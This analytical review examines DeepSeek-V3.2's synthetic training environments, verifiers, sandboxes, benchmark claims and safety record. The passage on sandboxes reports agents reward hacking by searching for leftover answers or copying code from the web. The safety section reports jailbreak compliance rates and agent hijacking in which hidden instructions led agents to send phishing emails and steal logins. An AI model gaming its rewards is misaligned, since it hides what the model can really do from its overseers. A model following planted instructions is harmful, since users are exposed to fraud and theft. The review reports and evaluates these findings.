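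| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 82% |

With 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error on pass@1 is up to about 9 points for V3.2-Exp and 13 or 14 for the other models. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro could easily be due to chance, but V3.2-Exp's deficit is too large to be explained that way. V3.2-Exp built each task and its solution together, one small step at a time, so it could create tasks that it usually fails to solve.

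The pass@4 column shows how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If V3.2-Exp had a 12% chance on every task, four attempts would solve 40% of them. It solved 26%, so its successes must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. GPT-5 failed all four attempts on 18% of the tasks, but the results don't show whether those tasks are very hard or broken.

The second experiment tested whether training on these tasks improves performance on other tasks. DeepSeek took V3.2 after fine-tuning but before RL and trained it only on the synthetic general tasks, with thinking mode off. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test work with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. For comparison, V3.2-Exp, whose agent training had covered only search and code,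 showed no improvement on these benchmarks.

The comparison of one checkpoint before and after training is fairly solid. The comparison with V3.2-Exp is weaker because it is a different model with its own fine-tuning and RL history. A proper control would have trained the same V3.2 checkpoint on search and code tasks for the same number of steps.

DeepSeek says the benchmarks' environments and tools did not appear in RL training. But the benchmarks have a similar form to the synthetic tasks, especially τ²-bench, where an agent calls functions that read and change a database under a set of rules. The experiment is therefore evidence that the training transfers to new tools and subjects within a familiar kind of task, but weaker evidence that it transfers to very different work.

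### Later experiments with synthetic environments

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for the transfer result. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 database-backed environments and trained Qwen3 models with RL on 526 of them. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe and from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of function calling.

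Training the 4-billion-parameter model on 10 environments severely reduced its performance, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further. These results support DeepSeek's decision to build many environments with only a few tasks in each.

Gains on τ²-bench alone can mislead. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 environments, scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, higher than Wang and colleagues' own model, but its BFCLv3 score fell to 36.8, well below where it had started. Wang and colleagues suspect that the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler overlap with τ²-bench.

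Training in a single environment transfers less reliably. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that such training raised scores in unseen environments by about 3 points on average. But one 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI, a simple grid world.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training transfers better when the environment presents more information and requires more planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what the agent sees also helped. DeepSeek's method of making tasks progressively harder may therefore improve transfer too, if the harder tasks require more planning.

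Synthetic environments can also supply examples for fine-tuning. In *EnvFactory* (2026), fine-tuning on rollouts from such environments brought the largest relative gains, and RL added further gains. DeepSeek's transfer experiment started after fine-tuning, so it measured only what RL contributed.

### Faulty verifiers

Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their environments. One model found bugs in 74% of the environments, and the other in 83%, but they found that these bugs made only 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible, respectively. Perhaps because of such bugs, training with verifiers that used only code produced worse models than training with a language-model judge that also saw the results of the code checks.

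DeepSeek's general tasks rely on verification code. V3.2's verifiers may be more reliable, because checking one submitted itinerary is simpler than checking every change to a database, and the pass@100 filter removes the worst cases. Nobody outside the company can measure this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, DeepSeek released neither the environments nor the pipeline.

Writing a verifier before seeing any attempts is hard for current models. Zhang and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write verifiers using different agent frameworks, then compared the verifiers' verdicts with the benchmarks' official ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, verifiers for τ²-bench scored between 0.16 and 0.73 with standard frameworks and 0.79 with the researchers' own framework. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, even their own framework reached only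 0.47. Verifiers that ran erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

DeepSeek's requirement that a known solution must pass catches many errors of this kind. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak ones, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the known correct fix. But a verifier can accept its author's solution and still reject a different correct one. If the model finds the accepted form even once in 100 attempts, the task passes DeepSeek's filter, and training then rewards only that form.

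### Sandboxes and reward hacking

Each rollout needs its own copy of the environment, because an agent changes files, installs software and starts programs as it works. DeepSeek runs these copies, or sandboxes, on a system called DSec. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that the system has served all of DeepSeek's agent training from V3.2 to V4.1. *DeepSeek-V4* reports hundreds of thousands of sandboxes running at once in a single cluster.

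A typical unit has about 160 machines, starts around 3 million sandboxes a day and runs up to 380,000 at a time. One machine can host up to 3,200 lightweight sandboxes because each does little while the model generates its next action.

DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to free GPUs for more urgent work. In V4's version of the system, DSec recorded each command and its result. When a job resumed, it reused those results, because running the commands again could have repeated their side effects.

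With so many attempts, agents also find ways to pass a task without solving it, which is called reward hacking. Huang and colleagues describe agents that searched their sandboxes for leftover answers or looked online for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. DeepSeek now removes leftovers from environments and restricts access to files and networks, but says these controls solve only part of the problem.

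V3.2's code tasks have an obvious weakness because their fixes come from GitHub, where an agent might find them. The V3.2 paper doesn't report how often this happened. The pass@100 filter on the general tasks would not remove such cases, because it counts a successful cheat as a solution.

DeepSeek has since added more checks. For V4.1-Flash's coding tasks, several agents attempt each new task, and another agent inspects the environment and the attempts for errors, tests that don't match the instructions and opportunities to cheat. A repair agent fixes what it can, and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek reinspects tasks when new RL runs use them, and it trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

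Many of the newer tasks come from real work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes building them from sessions in which employees and outside partners used DeepSeek's models, including some where the models failed. DeepSeek has not published defect rates for the new pipeline, so it is unclear how much the additional checks have improved the tasks.

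## Checking the claim of parity with closed models

DeepSeek says in the abstract of *DeepSeek-V3.2* that V3.2 "performs comparably to GPT-5" and that Speciale's reasoning is on a par with Gemini 3 Pro's. In the results section, DeepSeek limits the comparison with GPT-5 to reasoning tasks and concedes that V3.2 still trails the best closed models at using tools.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, nearly four months before V3.2, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. DeepSeek's tables leave out GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, two other closed models released that November. Even if V3.2 had fully matched GPT-5, it would not have matched the best closed models of December 2025.

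### DeepSeek's own scores

DeepSeek compared V3.2 in thinking mode with GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. These are some of the results, in percent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Benchmark | Subject | V3.2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 | contest mathematics | 92.5 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | olympiad mathematics | 78.3 | 76.0 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces | contest programming | 2386 | 2537 | 2708 |
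| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 82.4 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 25.1 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 73.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| τ²-bench | simulated customer service | 80.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| MCP-Mark | work with connected tools | 38.0 | 50.9 | 43.1 |
| Tool-Decathlon | long tasks across applications | 35.2 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

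DeepSeek compares V3.2 with GPT-5 on eight reasoning benchmarks. V3.2 wins on three, all in mathematics, and loses on five. Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. HMMT February has 30 problems, so V3.2's lead there amounts to little more than one problem. GPT-5 leads by 3.3 points on GPQA Diamond, but that test has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

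The Codeforces gap is more noticeable. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant rated 2386 finishes ahead of one rated 2537 about 30% of the time. Overall, DeepSeek's figures still support the claim of parity with GPT-5 in reasoning.

Gemini 3 Pro beats V3.2 on all eight benchmarks. DeepSeek calls V3.2 "slightly worse", which understates the 12.6-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam. Speciale closes part of the gap with Gemini. It beats Gemini by one or two points on each of the four mathematics benchmarks and nearly ties it on Codeforces, scoring 2701 to Gemini's 2708. But it trails by 6 points on GPQA and 7 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the claim of parity holds better for mathematics and programming contests than for science.

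DeepSeek admits that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributes this to training with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-5's training took about 16 times as much computation as V3.2's, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

The results for tool use are uneven. DeepSeek attributes the low MCP-Mark score to V3.2 rechecking its own work until the task no longer fits in its context. DeepSeek also lists complex tasks in general as a remaining weakness.

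### How test conditions change the scores

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, DeepSeek reports 46.4% for V3.2 in thinking mode with the agent framework Claude Code. Another framework, Terminus, doesn't work with the way V3.2 keeps its reasoning, so DeepSeek turned thinking off there and got 39.3%. Thinking accounts for the whole gain, because V3.2 without thinking scored 37.1% in Claude Code, slightly below its Terminus score. DeepSeek doesn't say which framework produced GPT-5's score of 35.2%, so V3.2's lead of 11 points may not come from a comparison on equal terms.

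The largest change comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. More than 20% of its tasks overflow V3.2's context. DeepSeek tried several remedies that start when a task has used 80% of the space:

| Method | V3.2's score |
|---|---|
| No context management | 51.4 |
| Summarize the work so far and restart | 60.2 |
| Delete all earlier tool calls and results | 67.6 |

GPT-5 scores 54.9, so V3.2 is either 3.5 points behind or 12.7 ahead, depending on the method. DeepSeek's table doesn't mark GPT-5's score as using any such method. Resets are a legitimate way to run an agent, and users can apply them too, but they let V3.2 take many more steps on each question. With summaries, it took 364 steps on average. DeepSeek warns that comparisons should account for the compute actually used.

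Smaller choices in how the tests were run also matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, V3.2 scores 25.1% with DeepSeek's prompt and 23.9% with the official one. On τ²-bench, V3.2 also simulated the customer it was tested with. SWE-bench Verified is the steadiest of the agent results, at 72% to 74% across three frameworks and with thinking on or off.

### The cost in tokens

Speciale needs 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro to reach the same Codeforces rating. The average output per problem, in thousands of tokens, shows how much this varies by subject:

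| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 42 | 77 | 29 | 22 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 27 | 45 | 31 | 18 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 19 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

V3.2 is reasonably token-efficient outside programming, and on IMOAnswerBench it beats GPT-5 with fewer tokens. Its stricter length limit was meant to reduce token use, but DeepSeek still names token efficiency as one of V3.2's main weaknesses compared with Gemini.

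A low price per token makes up for much of this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists V3.2 at $0.42 per million output tokens, while the median for its comparison group is $2.10. At V3.2's price, 77,000 tokens cost about three cents.

### How Speciale reached gold-medal scores

DeepSeek reports that Speciale achieved gold-medal scores in four 2025 contests without tools or internet access. Two were programming contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the ICPC World Finals for university teams. The others were the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the China Mathematical Olympiad.

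For each IOI problem, Speciale generated 500 candidate programs. DeepSeek discarded those that failed the sample tests or exceeded the length limit, and used V3.2-Exp to remove answers in which Speciale wrote that it could not solve the problem. It then submitted the 50 remaining programs with the longest reasoning.

The IOI's rules allow 50 submissions per problem and count the best result on each subtask, so different programs can earn different parts of the score. Speciale got 492 points out of 600, which would have placed it tenth. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it preferred long reasoning, but perhaps short attempts more often produced only partial solutions.

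No human contestant can write 500 programs per problem, but the procedure isn't especially expensive. If the 3,000 candidates for the six problems were as long as Speciale's Codeforces answers, they would total 231 million tokens and cost about $100 at V3.2's price. The bigger limitation is that a score based on 50 submissions is a poor measure of how good a single answer is.

The ICPC result is better evidence on that point. DeepSeek generated only 32 candidates per problem, and Speciale would have placed second, with 10 of the 12 problems solved, seven of them on the first submission.

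For the mathematical olympiads, Speciale wrote a proof, then graded and revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached a maximum number of revisions. At the IMO it earned 35 out of 42 points, exactly the cutoff for gold, with full marks on five problems and zero on the sixth. DeepSeek doesn't say who graded the final proofs, though it published the problems and the code that ran the loop.

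Only Speciale earned these medals. DeepSeek published Speciale's weights too, but at release offered the model only through the company's API, without tool use. Users of the ordinary V3.2 got a different model and usually a single attempt at each problem.

### Independent benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. In data running to May 2026, Epoch AI gives these scores, with the range of uncertainty where it matters here:

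| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 |

The ranges for V3.2 and GPT-5 overlap a lot, so the two could be tied, but the best estimate puts V3.2 slightly below o3, which is more than seven months older. The gap between V3.2 and GPT-5 is less than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

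Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of 144 for that experimental predecessor, so the new post-training may have added two or three points. A difference that small could easily be due to uncertainty in the scores.

On Vals AI's *DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking)* page, the model ranks much higher on academic tests than on tests of professional work. It is 20th of 85 models on GPQA and 21st of 90 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but 55th of 82 on corporate finance and 57th of 63 on case law. It ranks 24th of 28 on Vals AI's overall index.

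These ranks change as new models arrive. Vals AI also limited answers to 20,480 tokens, less than half the number V3.2 uses on average on Codeforces. The limit probably lowered V3.2's scores on long problems, and may explain why a model known for mathematics came 14th of 15 on ProofBench. It is a less convincing explanation for the legal and financial scores.

### CAISI's tests of the next model

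The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested V3.2's successor, V4 Pro, in April 2026. On DeepSeek's benchmarks, V4 Pro had scored close to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind the frontier.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
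|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro keeps up with closed models on public mathematics and science tests but falls well behind on private tests and hacking. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them based on DeepSeek's scores.

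To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and fits them so that the probability of success is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

It then rescales ability so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

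A single ability score poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles determine 40% of the result. It also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Its fixed token budgets for agent tasks may penalize models that use many tokens.

CAISI isn't neutral either. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear "that American AI dominates". But the weak result on PortBench doesn't depend on the weighting and is hard to dismiss.

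CAISI's report on V4 Pro gives no score for V3.2 and doesn't list the 35 models behind its chart of progress. But if V4 Pro, the stronger successor, only equalled GPT-5, V3.2 was probably below GPT-5 on the same broad range of tasks. DeepSeek's narrower claim about reasoning could still be right, since V4 Pro falls short mostly in other areas.

Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a rival model released in November 2025, support the same conclusion. Its scores on DeepSeek's reasoning benchmarks are close to V3.2's. CAISI found that Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, 93.1% to 91.8%, but trailed it by 3 points on GPQA and nearly 8 on a mock AIME. On Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

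The same evaluation has another example of how much the setup affects scores. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek's table lists it at 74.9%.

### What users reported

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged V3.2 a good open model in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, strongest in mathematics but weaker in practice than on benchmarks. Mowshowitz asked readers for their experiences, got almost no replies, and took the silence as a sign that the model wasn't exciting. The lack of replies is weak evidence, since a slow model may attract few users whatever its abilities.

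The model was slow. A tester quoted by Mowshowitz measured 30 to 40 tokens per second. At that speed, an average Codeforces answer takes V3.2 about 20 minutes and Speciale more than half an hour. Some of the slowness comes from the hosting rather than the model. Because the weights are open, other companies can try to serve it faster.

Users who favored V3.2 liked how it replied as well as its price. Teortaxes, a commentator and longtime DeepSeek enthusiast, found Claude Opus 4.5's replies "often less sharp, less interesting" than V3.2's. John Pressman preferred V3.2's blunt and partly mistaken criticism of an idea to Opus's unearned agreement. A user named Vinicius called V3.2 "insanely good for research" but found no use for Speciale. Teortaxes said Speciale sometimes got stuck in loops.

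Mowshowitz also quotes independent tests that support the mathematical claims. Speciale tied with Gemini 3 Pro for first place on one small benchmark and cost $1.07, compared with $20.64 for GPT-5. Mowshowitz accepts that the benchmark results are probably real, and one explanation in the discussion is that American companies put more work into making their models convenient for common tasks.

### No information about safety testing

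*DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't mention safety tests or misuse, even though a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Mowshowitz called DeepSeek "an irresponsible lab" for this. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found no mention of misuse or safety in the model card either. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek ran safety tests without publishing them.

The closest official evidence concerns earlier models. In September 2025, CAISI tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. Even R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%.

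CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

These numbers may not apply to V3.2, which had new post-training. But hijacking is a particular concern for V3.2 because DeepSeek built it to use search engines and other tools, and none of the agent tasks DeepSeek describes trains the model to resist hijacking.

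Open models can do better at resisting hijacking. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. But users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, so good results in such tests don't rule out misuse.

### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

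Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. This difference may arise because developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or because the private ones cover skills that open models lack.

The disagreement persists even for the same model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated the lag from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and the results are much smaller than CAISI's:

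| Open model | CAISI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months (equal to GPT-5) | 2.2 months (equal to Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (equal to GPT-5.2) | 3.4 months (equal to GPT-5.4) |

On that index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points in April 2026, 8 fewer than GPT-5.5. A year earlier, the best open model was about 13 points behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three.

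The most recent figures come from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses another Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Closed-model companies may also have stronger models they haven't released.
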